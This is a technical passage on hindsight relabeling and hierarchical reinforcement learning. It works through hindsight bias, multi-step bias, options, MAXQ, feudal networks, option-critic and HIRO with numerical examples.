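Suppose the record consists of two attempts. The first would earn 10 on task A and 1 on task B, and the second would earn 9 on A and 4 on B. Assigning attempts by reward alone would put both under A and leave the agent with no example of B. If the tasks are equally common and Z is the average of e^R over the two attempts, log Z is about 9.6 for A and 3.4 for B. The first attempt then goes to A with 94% probability, and the second goes to B with 78% probability.

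Relabeling with the final state is the special case of this formula where the reward is 0 for ending at the goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that this reward is rarely the measure of success people care about.

Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler approximation. They draw random candidate tasks and relabel the attempt with the task on which it beats the largest share of recent attempts. They report better final performance than their baselines, with as little as 20% of the experience. But most of their tasks had dense rewards, so this result is better evidence about sharing data between tasks than about getting a first success.

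### Copying relabeled attempts

An attempt can also serve as a demonstration of how to reach the goal it reached. The agent then trains by supervised learning to make each recorded action more probable, given the state and that goal, and needs no value function.

Imitating relabeled attempts is simple, but it copies their flaws. If an agent wanders for 40 steps before reaching a spot 5 steps from where it began, an imitator learns to wander too. A Q-learner with a discount factor below 1 can do better, because it can combine pieces of different attempts and assigns higher value to quicker routes. Imitation can also misjudge what counts as success. If a puck shoots through a position without stopping, an imitator may treat the shot as a good way of getting it there. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' method, the recalculated reward is 0 only while the puck is near the position and −1 once it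 has passed, so a shot that stops there scores higher.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, also criticise pure imitation for tying the agent to its past behaviour. They keep an off-policy learner and add two terms that steer its policy. The first imitates relabeled attempts, and the second pulls the policy towards the actions it would take for other goals the agent has visited. If the agent has never got from a particular state to the goal, the first term gives no guidance, but the second can still steer it towards a state from which the goal might be reachable. This relies on the assumption that all states satisfying a goal are about equally good starting points for the next one, which is reasonable for a robot in an open maze but less so if its battery may be flat when it arrives.

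### Learning about every goal at once

Relabeling usually copies each step with only a few new goals, because every extra copy takes time to process. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, avoid the copies by changing the network. A standard network takes a state and a goal and gives a value for each action. Theirs takes only the state and gives a value for every combination of goal and action, so a single update covers all the goals, including those the agent didn't reach. The idea of learning about all goals from each step goes back at least to 1993, but the computation it required had kept it out of favour.

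The method was tested on Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting in a new world each episode. The agent had 512 goals, from collecting one piece of wood to crafting a diamond pickaxe. Updating all of them made training only 34% slower than updating one, whereas ordinary relabeling with all 512 would have been 264 times slower than the new method.

On the full game, learners that updated only the goal they were pursuing did poorly, and hindsight experience replay did only slightly better. The all-goals network did much better overall but worse than the others on some easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this weakness to the network having to produce outputs for 512 goals when the agent needs only one. They therefore trained it alongside a standard goal-conditioned network, and the combination gave the best results. When the goal was to collect coal, the all-goals network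 learned a mediocre policy early on, which produced some successes from which the standard network learned a good policy. Trained alone, the standard network never collected any coal.

The advantage depends on having many goals. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, a plain on-policy learner did fairly well, and the all-goals network on its own did worse than hindsight experience replay. The method also needs a list of goals short enough to fit in the network's output.

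Matthews and colleagues also compared the all-goals method with *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which uses a matching task instead of a reward. For each state and action, the network receives one state that came later in the same attempt and many random states, and learns to identify the later one. A high score means the action tends to lead to that state, so the agent can pick the action that scores highest for its goal. Like the all-goals method, it uses many goals in each update. With a simulated four-legged robot, the all-goals method did best in a small maze, but in a larger maze it performed about as well as contrastive learning and hindsight experience replay. All the methods used small networks, with two layers of 256 units, and the ranking could be different with large ones.

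### Relabeling written instructions

Matthews and colleagues note that robots and game-playing agents increasingly take their goals as written instructions. Relabeling then means writing a new instruction that fits what the agent did. Suppose a language-model agent is told to book a train to Leeds but books one to York. The record of this failed attempt can be relabeled as a success for the instruction "book a train to York".

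No simple map from states to goals can write that instruction. Another language model could, but then its mistakes end up in the agent's training data. If it labels a nonrefundable ticket as refundable, the agent learns to buy the wrong kind of ticket.

In some tasks, a program can work out which goal a failed attempt reached. If a model is asked to make 26 from the numbers 2, 5 and 8 and writes 2 × 5 + 8, it has failed, but a program can calculate that it correctly made 18. Most failures in mathematics are less useful, because a proof with a false step usually doesn't prove anything else, and a wrong answer is seldom the right answer to another question worth asking.

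GRPO and similar methods learn from answers that the current model gave to the question in the record. An answer the model wrote while trying to make 26 isn't a fair sample of its answers for 18, so the trainer would have to weight it, as Rauber and colleagues do, or use it as a demonstration.

### Goals that relabeling doesn't help with

Relabeling doesn't help if the agent keeps reaching the same goal. If the arm never touches the box, the box ends every attempt where it began. The relabeled goal is then the box's starting position, which was already met before the agent acted, so the agent learns nothing about moving boxes. This may be why pick-and-place required starting some attempts with the box already grasped, or placing some targets on the table. Designers can detect the problem by counting the relabeled records that already satisfy their new goal at the first step.

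A second difficulty is that relabeling still relies on random exploration to reach the real goal, so an agent with a very distant goal may learn only from failures, as Lyu and Sato (2024) point out in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*. What the agent learns nearby can also mislead it. For example, a U-shaped maze may have its goal just behind the wall next to the start. The agent has so far reached only places best approached in a straight line, so it heads straight for the goal and hits the wall. An agent with this problem has a high success rate on goals near the start and almost no success on the ones that matter.

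One remedy is to give the agent easier goals for a while. The MEGA method picks them from rarely visited places that the agent has already reached, so the area it can reach gradually spreads towards the real goals. Matthews and colleagues similarly set only goals that the agent had met at least once. This would even help the lock learner that keeps a separate table for each goal. After reaching goal 3, it would sometimes guess the next choice correctly and succeed at goal 4.

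Lyu and Sato instead extend relabeling to the direction of travel. If a robot has walked from A to B, they add a reversed record of it walking from B to A. They report large improvements in several mazes, in all of which every move can be undone. The method would produce false records in any environment where some actions can't be undone.

Some goals don't fit the method at all. Many different states satisfy "wash up the dishes", and one state may satisfy several goals at once, so there is no single goal to read off. Matthews and colleagues deal with this by checking each of their 512 goals separately, which needs a reliable test for every one. (When actions have random results, picking goals after seeing the outcome can also make risky actions look better than they are.)

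### What the goal leaves out

In the robot-arm experiments, success depended only on the object's position. If the arm knocked over a glass while pushing a box to the target, the attempt would still earn full reward. If the designers care about the glass, the success criterion is at fault, and the agent would have the same incentive without relabeling.

But relabeling can introduce this fault into a criterion that didn't have it. Suppose the original reward requires the box to be at the target and the glass to be intact. The arm breaks the glass and leaves the box in the wrong place, so the attempt fails. If the relabeling code checks only the box's final position, it records the attempt as a success. The agent then learns that breaking glasses is acceptable, although nobody changed the reward for real attempts.

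Designers can prevent this by recalculating the entire reward for the new goal, including the condition about the glass. An attempt that breaks the glass then counts as a failure regardless of the new target. This is correct, but the agent loses what it could have learned about moving the box. Alternatively, designers can make the state of the glass part of the goal. The attempt then counts as a success at "box here, glass broken", and the agent can learn from it without confusing it with "box here, glass intact". This requires the policy's input to include whether the glass is broken, and the agent needs enough attempts that leave the glass intact.

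Li and colleagues take a similar approach to costs that vary by degree. In one example, a point has to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its energy use, and each task has its own reward function covering all three. An attempt that reaches the target but wastes energy can then be relabeled with a task where energy matters little. But every such addition makes the goals harder to match, and it covers only the side effects that the designers thought of. To find others, the designers have to watch what else changes during successful attempts, because breaking the glass doesn't lower the success rate.

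## When relabeling overstates the value of risky actions

Relabeled records can mislead as a group even when each one is accurate. Relabeling picks only goals that the agent reached, so an attempt cut short by an accident never becomes a hindsight example of failing to reach a goal. The learner then overestimates the value of actions that work only by luck. In *USHER*, Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022) explain this error, called *hindsight bias*, as a form of survivorship bias and say that in practice it gives agents a tendency to "run red lights". The reward and the best policy haven't changed, but the agent's estimates favor a different policy.

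### How accidents disappear from the data

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a charging point, with a discount factor of 0.95. One route takes 3 steps across loose gravel, where the robot gets stuck 75% of the time. Another takes 8 steps and always works. The true values are

risky route: 0.25 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.21

safe route: 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

Suppose that every record used in training has a hindsight goal. When the robot gets across, the records show that 3 steps led to the charging point. When it gets stuck, the new goal is a spot on the gravel. This leaves no failures in the records for the charging point, so the learner values the risky route at 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. That is four times its true value and more than the safe route is worth.

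Standard training also keeps some original goals, so the data still includes some failures. Suppose all 100 attempts on the risky route aim for the charging point, and each step gets four extra copies, with the charging point as their goal whenever the robot reached it. The 25 successes then produce 125 records of a safe crossing, against 75 records of getting stuck. The apparent success rate is 62.5%, and the risky route's estimated value is 0.54, which is still too high but no longer exceeds the safe route's value. With ten extra copies, the estimate rises to 0.67 and the robot chooses the risky route again.

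Practising many goals can make the bias worse. If the robot crosses the gravel on its way to a goal beyond the charging point, relabeling can add a success for the charging point, but if it gets stuck, no failure is recorded for the charging point because that wasn't its goal.

Schramm and colleagues built a small grid world with a similar choice, where a square on the short route had a 75% chance of stopping the robot. When trained with eight hindsight goals for each original goal, the robot learned to take the short route. When trained with ordinary Q-learning, it took the long route and succeeded more often.

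### Two theorems

Blier and Ollivier proved that the bias disappears in deterministic environments, provided the agent can reach every goal from every starting state and sometimes tries every action. The average update in relabeled Q-learning then moves the values towards the same target as in ordinary Q-learning, so correct values stay correct.

The proof depends on how often each next state appears in the data. Q-learning moves Q(s, a, g) towards the average of r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) over the next states s′ in its records. This average is right only if each next state is as common in the records for goal g as it is after action a in state s generally. Relabeling chooses g from what happened after s′, so the goal can depend on the outcome of the action. For example, a hindsight record for the charging point exists only if the robot got across. In a deterministic environment, the state and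 action already determine s′, so the goal adds no information about it. Relabeling then changes only how often each combination of state, action and goal is updated, and the two conditions ensure that every combination is updated.

Their other theorem applies to any environment with a finite number of states, each of which can be a goal, and an added action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. If relabeled Q-learning converges in such an environment, it overestimates the value of this action for every goal.

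To prove this, Blier and Ollivier first show that the learner values frozen states correctly, since nothing more can happen in them. The estimated value of jumping then depends only on how often a jump appears to land on the goal. With 100 states, the true chance is 1%, and records with their original goals show the same rate. But a frozen agent never leaves the state where it landed, so hindsight relabeling can only use that state as the new goal, and the jump succeeds in every relabeled record. Any mixture of the two kinds of record therefore gives a success rate above 1%. If four in five records are relabeled, the apparent rate is about 80%.

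An overestimate doesn't guarantee that the agent will jump, because another action may still look better. In Blier and Ollivier's experiment, the agent moved through a four-dimensional space with random noise on every move. The relabeling agent did learn to jump every time, while ordinary Q-learning learned to reach its goals. Without the jump action, relabeling learned fastest despite the noise. Noise that affects all actions about equally is probably fairly harmless, because it inflates their values without changing their ranking.

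### Attempts to correct the bias

*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) makes the rewards in relabeled records larger than those in real ones. For example, if a step that misses the goal normally earns a reward of −1, it might earn −0.5 in a relabeled record. Lanka and Wu tested this on two simulated tasks, where an arm had to touch a target or flick a spinner into position. Agents learned faster when relabeled rewards were larger than real ones and slower when they were smaller, although ordinary relabeling sometimes caught up later.

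Lanka and Wu worried instead that a policy given the new goal would probably not have chosen the recorded action. One-step Q-learning can still learn from that action, because Q(s, a, g) measures what an action is worth, not how likely the policy is to choose it. The faster learning therefore probably has another cause. Their method also wouldn't help the robot on the gravel, since larger rewards don't restore the missing accidents.

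Blier and Ollivier found a way to learn from every attempt without letting its outcome choose the goal. They shrink the area that counts as reaching a goal and increase the reward in proportion. In the limit, the agent almost never collects this *infinitely sparse reward*, but its average effect can be calculated exactly. With a table of values q, each recorded step leads to two updates:

q(s, a, m(s)) ← q(s, a, m(s)) + η

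q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η(γ max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g))

Here m(s) is the goal that state s satisfies, η is the size of the update, and g is a goal drawn at random. The first update rewards the agent for the goal it has reached. The second carries value back from the next state. Because g doesn't depend on what happened next, this update counts accidents as often as they occur.

The drawback of these methods is high variance. A random goal usually has little to do with the current step, so what the agent learns about a goal spreads slowly to earlier states. A neural network also has to represent values that are very large near the goal and tiny elsewhere. The methods learned to reach goals when the jump action was available, but they did not learn to push a cube with a robot arm, a task that is easy with relabeling. They also failed when the test space had more than 15 dimensions, while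 relabeling still worked.

USHER, the method of Schramm and colleagues, keeps the hindsight goals and corrects how much each record counts. Its value function takes one goal that steers the policy and another that determines the reward, and relabeling changes only the second. The value function therefore estimates how much reward the robot would collect for reaching the charging point while heading for, say, the door. To choose actions, the agent sets both goals to its target location.

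With the steering goal fixed, a network can learn the probability that relabeling will pick a given scoring goal from the rest of the attempt. Let f(s, a) be this probability before the outcome of an action is known, and f(s′) the probability afterwards. Schramm and colleagues show that relabeling makes the next state s′ appear f(s′)/f(s, a) times as often as it should. For the charging point, this ratio is 4 if the robot gets across the gravel and 0 if it gets stuck.

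Dividing by the ratio would correct the surplus of successes, but no weight can restore failures that never appear. USHER therefore draws a share α of the scoring goals at random and gives each record the weight

W = f(s, a) / (α f(s, a) + (1 − α) f(s′))

Suppose half the records for the charging point have randomly drawn goals, so α = 0.5. A quarter of these show a successful crossing, as do all the hindsight records, so 62.5% of all the records show success. The formula gives successes a weight of 0.4 and failures a weight of 2. The weighted share of successes is then 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25, which is the true success rate.

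Extreme weights make learning erratic, so USHER keeps them between a lower and an upper limit. Performance was best with limits of about 0.77 and 1.3, but these may still leave some bias. Limits wider than 0.5 and 2 left negligible bias in most environments. On the gravel, the narrower limits would leave an apparent success rate of 50%, and the wider ones 29%.

In a driving task with a traffic light, the agent trained with ordinary relabeling learned to run the red light, while the agent trained with USHER waited and succeeded more often. In another task, a car had to steer around walls with random noise added to its actions. Ordinary relabeling did well with little noise but increasingly overestimated its returns as the noise grew, while the noise affected USHER much less. When a robot threw a ball in unpredictable wind, USHER reached a success rate of 75%, compared with 55% for ordinary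 relabeling. The two methods did equally well on deterministic robot-arm tasks, so the correction did little harm where it wasn't needed.

Schramm and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot with a shortcut that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, USHER succeeded almost every time and ordinary relabeling about half the time. On the physical robot, USHER succeeded 6 times out of 10 and ordinary relabeling 4 times out of 10. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in USHER's favour about one time in three. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Its proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, but the agent couldn't observe the wind.

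An earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, also used weights, but Schramm and colleagues believe its derivation is wrong. It assumes that the next state is independent of the goal, given the state and action. This is true when the goal is chosen before the attempt, since telling the robot where to go doesn't change the gravel, but a goal chosen afterwards depends on what happened, and that dependence causes the bias. If the hindsight goal is the charging point, for example, the robot certainly got across.

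### A different bias from multi-step updates

Learning with relabeling is often slow because one-step Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time. A multi-step update adds up the rewards from n recorded steps before using an estimate for the rest. This is faster, but the recorded rewards depend on old actions that the current policy might not take.

Suppose a good first step leaves the robot 2 steps from its goal, but it then wanders for 6. With a discount factor of 0.95 and correct estimates, the one-step target for that first step is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. A target based on the whole record is 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, because it blames the first step for the wandering. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, give the shortfall as

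B = Σ γ^i [Q(s_i, π(s_i)) − Q(s_i, a_i)], for i from 1 to n − 1

where a_i is the recorded action i steps later and π(s_i) is what the current policy would do instead. The shortfall is 0 when n is 1 or when the policy would repeat the recorded actions. It is usually positive otherwise, since training teaches the policy to choose better actions. This *off-policy bias* therefore tends to make values too low, whereas hindsight bias makes them too high.

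Yang and colleagues found that performance on simulated arm and hand tasks fell as n increased. They propose averaging over targets of different lengths, or using a learned model of the environment to simulate what the current policy would do, but neither addresses hindsight bias.

*Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studied only deterministic environments, where hindsight bias cannot occur, but still found off-policy bias. Wu and Chen argue that some of this bias is useful, because an old record may contain a quicker route than the current policy would take. Their method therefore emphasises the highest targets, but in a random environment those targets could simply be the result of luck.

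*VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, uses returns from whole stretches of a record. With a reward of 1 on arrival, its target is γ^d, where d is the number of steps the recorded agent took to reach the relabeled goal. This target is too low if the agent wandered and too high if it reached the goal by luck.

### How to check for hindsight bias

Schramm and colleagues measure bias as the return an agent gets minus the value it predicted at the start. Designers with a simulator can use this measure to test for bias.

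1. Choose a source of randomness that the simulator can control, such as the chance of slipping, and train an agent at several levels of it, including zero. Use one-step updates to exclude off-policy bias.

2. Run each trained policy from the real starting states towards the original goals, without exploration noise. Record the predicted value before each attempt and the discounted return after it.

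3. Subtract the average return from the average prediction, and see whether the gap grows with the randomness. The gap at zero randomness shows how large the other errors are.

4. At the noisiest level, train again with fewer hindsight goals. Randomness can also worsen Q-learning's general tendency to overestimate, but if the gap shrinks, relabeling is probably responsible.

The goals must be original ones, because the agent reached every hindsight goal by definition. On the gravel, the worst-case prediction is 0.86 and the average return is 0.21, a gap large enough that ten attempts would usually reveal it. A gap doesn't prove that the agent is choosing badly, because noise can inflate the estimated value of every action equally. USHER underestimated its returns on the ball-throwing task and still did better than ordinary relabeling. Designers should therefore compare success rates too,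 ideally with those of a policy that takes a known safe route.

### Lucky routes in recent methods

Hindsight bias also occurs in methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Transitive RL, a 2026 method, estimates the value of a long route by multiplying the values of two shorter ones. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (*GTRL*, 2026) point out that this treats every recorded step as one the agent can repeat at will. They prove that, in a random environment, the underlying rule settles on the value of the luckiest possible route, and that more data doesn't correct this.

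In the paper's example, a teleporter sends the agent to A or B with equal probability. The goal is 1 step from A and 10 steps from B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 0.938, but the rule gives 0.980, as if the agent always landed at A. The error is small here because both routes eventually succeed. If B were a dead end, the true value would be 0.490 and the rule would still give 0.980.

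Chowdhury and colleagues add one-step targets for goals drawn from the entire dataset, so that the values also reflect the unlucky outcomes. They weight hindsight goals much as USHER does, but calculate the weights from the existing value network instead of training another estimate. They report that their method had the highest average success rate on 19 simulated tasks, some random and some deterministic.

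Imitating relabeled attempts has the same flaw. Chowdhury and colleagues note that it fails in random environments unless the goals leave out anything determined by chance. Written goals can easily include such details by mistake. Suppose a language-model agent has to find a train ticket for under £20, but buys the first one listed, which costs £25. Relabeling could turn this into a success at "buy a ticket for £25". If prices change every day, the first ticket listed will usually cost something else, but every attempt relabeled with that instruction will be one where it cost £25. "Buy the first ticket listed" would be a safer label, because it describes what the agent controlled.

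Relabeling is now used for robots that follow written instructions and for language-model agents. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a robot policy on its own failed attempts, relabeled as the tasks they did accomplish. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabeled attempts to write advice for later tasks. Relabeling raised the share of successful attempts from half to about two-thirds, and the paper says the remaining failures help prevent overconfidence. But failures at other tasks can't show how often buying the first ticket would fail to reach £25.

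BREW also runs the agent again on the relabeled task, and the paper notes that the new attempt may not follow the same path as the old one. Repeating each relabeled task several times would give designers a success rate and show which labels came from lucky attempts, but it would require extra attempts, which relabeling was meant to avoid.

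## Splitting a long task into subgoals

Relabeling gives an agent successes to learn from, but the agent still works through a long task one action at a time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the task into parts. A higher-level policy sets a *subgoal*, an intermediate state or condition, and a lower-level policy tries to reach it before the higher level sets the next one.

In the 20-choice lock, let the subgoals be to get past choices 5, 10, 15 and 20, and let the lower level earn a reward for reaching each one. Five guesses in a row are right once in 32 attempts on average. The agent then repeats the first five choices and guesses the next five, which takes another 32 attempts, and so on. It opens the lock after about 4 × 32 = 128 attempts instead of a million. Shorter segments help further, up to a point:

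| Segments | Choices in each | Average attempts to open the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 5 | 128 |
| 5 | 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 |

These figures assume that the agent never forgets a segment. If it gets each learned choice right 95% of the time, four segments take about 196 attempts. At 80%, they take about 1,340, mostly because the agent rarely reaches the last segment.

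The figures also depend on rewarding the subgoals. If the agent is rewarded only for opening the lock, an attempt that fails at choice 18 earns the same as one that fails at choice 2, and dividing the lock into four doesn't help. So the higher level can keep the task's own reward, but the lower level trains on an added reward for reaching subgoals. The added reward is harmless in the lock, because the only way to open it passes through every subgoal. In other tasks, it can lead the lower level to do things the designers don't want, as shaping can. Training the higher level on the task's reward offers some protection, because the higher level can learn to stop setting subgoals that don't help, but it has less control over how the lower level reaches the subgoals it sets.

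### Actions that last several steps

The standard way to describe behaviour that lasts several steps is as an *option*. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three parts: a set of states where it can start, a policy, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. An option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door, reach for the handle and turn it, and stop once the door is open. A single action is an option that always lasts one step. In 2022, *Reward-Respecting Subtasks* still called options the most common way to formulate behaviour of varying length.

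Q-learning needs only a small change to handle options. When option o starts in state s and stops k steps later in state s′, the update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + η[r + γ^k max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where r is the discounted reward collected on the way, η is the size of the update and o′ ranges over the options available in s′. The exponent k keeps the accounts honest. Imagine that one option takes 6 steps to reach a doorway, another takes 4 more to reach the goal, and being at the goal is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the second option is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 at the doorway, and the first is worth 0.9⁶ × 0.66 ≈ 0.35. That is also the value of ten single steps, 0.9¹⁰, so bundling steps together doesn't make a route look shorter. But value has travelled back from the goal in two updates instead of ten.

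Sutton and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where a third of moves went in the wrong direction. They gave the agent eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two doorways. When the agent planned with single actions, each round of planning spread correct values by one cell. With the doorway options, it had a complete and optimal policy after two rounds. A Q-learning agent with these options also reached the goal much sooner, even in its first episode.

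The goal in that test was a doorway, which Sutton and colleagues acknowledge was a favourable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, an agent with only the doorway options could reach it only by chance while moving between doorways, and in the long term it did worse than agents that could also take single steps. A fixed set of options therefore limits how good a policy can be. Adding single steps removes that limit, but the extra choices can slow planning.

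Sutton and colleagues gave the agent ready-made options for reaching doorways. To show that an agent could also learn these options, they assigned each one a value of 1 for ending at its target doorway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. They chose these subgoals by hand and left open where subgoals should come from in general.

### Good parts and a bad whole

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy for a task split into subtasks. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. In a *recursively optimal* policy, the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

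To see the difference, consider a robot in a room with two doors. Every move costs 1, and its goal is in the next room, 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The robot is 3 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower. If the first subtask is simply to leave the room, the best policy for it takes the lower door:

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
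|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The robot then takes the shortest path to the goal from there. Each part is optimal for its own subtask, so the policy is recursively optimal, but the full route is 3 moves longer than necessary, and more training won't shorten it.

Dietterich fixes this by giving the doors different values, −2 for the upper one and −6 for the lower. Leaving by the upper door then scores −5 and leaving by the lower one −8, so the best policy for the subtask is also best for the whole task. But these are the doors' values under the best overall policy, and the agent is still trying to learn that policy. Potential-based shaping has the same problem. An earlier method starts with guessed values, solves the whole hierarchy, corrects the guesses and repeats, but this isn't always faster than solving the undivided task.

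Dietterich nevertheless aimed for recursive optimality, because it lets an agent learn a subtask without knowing what comes next. The same policy for leaving a room can then be used in many tasks. He gave every acceptable ending of a subtask a value of 0 and every other ending a large penalty, such as −100. This worked well on his test problems.

It is easy to define the acceptable endings of a subtask incorrectly. Suppose the subtask for the second room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door will usually be closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it, the subtask for the first room begins again, and the robot shuttles between the rooms forever. Dietterich found such bugs easy to make and hard to avoid in complex environments. They show up as a high success rate on every subtask but a low one on the whole task.

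### Managers and workers

Designers who don't want to list the subtasks can train the higher level to choose them. In *feudal* reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in 1993, a manager sets subgoals and workers learn to reach them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that the manager learns from the task's reward. Dayan and Hinton wanted to hide that reward from the workers completely.

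Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A network first turns the agent's observations into a list of numbers, which serves as the state. The manager outputs a direction in which the state should change, and the worker earns reward for moving it that way. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary state.

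The reward uses the cosine of the angle between the requested direction and the actual movement. If the manager asks for east and the worker moves 3 units east and 4 north, the cosine is 0.6. If it moves straight east, the cosine is 1, however far it goes. The manager then learns from what happened over the next c steps, by changing its direction g_t along

[Q(s_t, g_t) − V(s_t)] ∇ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

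If those steps turned out better than the manager expected, the first factor is positive and the manager's choice shifts towards the direction in which the worker moved; if they turned out worse, it shifts away from that direction. The manager can therefore benefit when the worker departs from the chosen direction and gets a better result than expected.

The worker can practise following directions before the task produces any reward, but this practice doesn't give the manager a first success. Until it gets a reward from the task, the manager can't learn which directions are better.

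### Learning options from the task's reward alone

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) avoid subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options, and each part of the system is trained to increase the task's own reward.

1. The agent picks an option and takes actions from that option's policy.

2. After each action, it updates its estimate of how much reward will follow, including the reward it will collect after the option ends.

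3. It makes actions with higher estimates more probable within the option.

4. It compares the value of continuing the option, Q(s, o), with V(s), the average value of choosing again. If the difference A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s) is positive, it makes stopping in that state less likely, and if A is negative, more likely.

5. If the option stops, the agent picks another.

This method isn't prone to the robot's mistake with the two doors because its estimates include what happens after the option ends. Bacon and colleagues point out that subgoal-based methods don't account for how a change to one option affects the rest of the task.

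The experiment used a version of the four rooms with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the goal moved after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, the agent with options learned the original task about as fast as two agents without them, and it recovered faster after the goal moved. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although it was given no information that doorways were useful.

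The agent started from random cells in a small grid, so it could often find the goal by chance. In the lock, it would still need about a million attempts to succeed once. Training options only on the task's reward keeps that reward as the objective at every level, but the agent must still reach it by chance the first time.

The options can also collapse. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that option-critic often produces options that stop after every step, or a single option that runs for the whole episode.

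The termination rule explains the short options. If the agent always chose the best option, V would equal the highest Q, so A could never be positive and stopping could only become more likely. Occasional random choices help very little. If two options are worth 0.60 and 0.58, and the agent picks the better one except for a random choice 10% of the time, V is 0.599, so A is 0.001 for the better option and −0.019 for the other. The push towards stopping the worse option is 19 times as strong as the push towards continuing the better one. The opposite collapse, in which one option performs the whole task, occurs because sharing the task among several options earns no more reward.

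Designers can detect both problems by recording how long options last and what share of the steps each one controls. A common remedy for short options is to add a small penalty for switching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes another, in which the agent follows long options for efficiency and learns shorter, more reactive ones from the same experience. Despite these difficulties, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds on option-critic for networks that route each input to a few specialised parts.

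### When the lower level keeps changing

When two levels are trained together and the higher one learns from stored experience, that experience becomes outdated as the lower level improves. Suppose the higher level once gave a simulated four-legged robot, usually called an ant, the subgoal of moving 2 metres east. The ant could barely walk and covered half a metre. Once the ant has learned to walk, the stored result no longer matches what the same subgoal would produce.

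FeUdal Networks avoid the problem by training on-policy (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2025), but they can't reuse old attempts. HIRO, by Nachum, Lee and colleagues, corrects its records of old attempts so that it can reuse them.

1. Every c steps, the higher level requests a change in the state, such as new positions for the ant's body and legs.

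2. The lower level tries to make that change. At each step, its reward is minus the remaining distance to the requested state.

3. The higher level stores the starting state, its request, the total task reward over the c steps and the state at the end.

4. Before learning from an old record, it replaces the request with one that would lead the current lower level to take roughly the recorded actions. It considers ten candidates: the original request, the change that actually occurred and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the candidate with the smallest sum of squared differences between the recorded actions and those the lower level would now take.

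In the example, the new request would probably be for about half a metre. This differs from ordinary hindsight relabeling, which picks the goal from the outcome alone. The correction isn't exact. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that no request will make the current lower level reproduce the old actions exactly, so it may end up somewhere else after c steps.

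In 10 million steps, HIRO learned to succeed 99% of the time in a U-shaped maze, 92% when the ant had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. A single policy made almost no progress on these tasks. Without the correction, HIRO still did quite well in the maze but noticeably worse on the tasks with blocks.

Nachum and colleagues found no version of option-critic that performed reasonably, and suggest that this is mainly because its options rely on the task's reward, which makes it hard to learn to walk. Their version of FeUdal Networks succeeded on none of the three tasks, but they had to rebuild it without the original code. These results suggest that much of HIRO's success comes from the added reward for the lower level. HIRO's top-level reward wasn't sparse, since the ant earned reward for approaching its target, so the experiments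 don't show that a hierarchy can find a first success when the only reward is for completing the task.

### Using hindsight at every level

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) addresses that harder case with hierarchical actor-critic, a method in which every level has a goal-conditioned policy. Each level passes a subgoal to the one below, which has at most H actions to reach it. Every level receives a reward of 0 when it reaches its goal and −1 otherwise. The levels learn from three kinds of altered record.

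- *Hindsight actions.* If the higher level asks for state A and the lower level ends in state B, the record shows that the higher level asked for B. The higher level thus learns as if the lower one always did what it was told, and doesn't have to wait for it to improve.

- *Hindsight goals.* Each level also replaces its own goal with a state it reached, as in ordinary relabeling.

- *Subgoal tests.* In a random share of cases, the lower level tries to reach its subgoal without exploration noise. If it fails, the higher level receives a penalty of −H.

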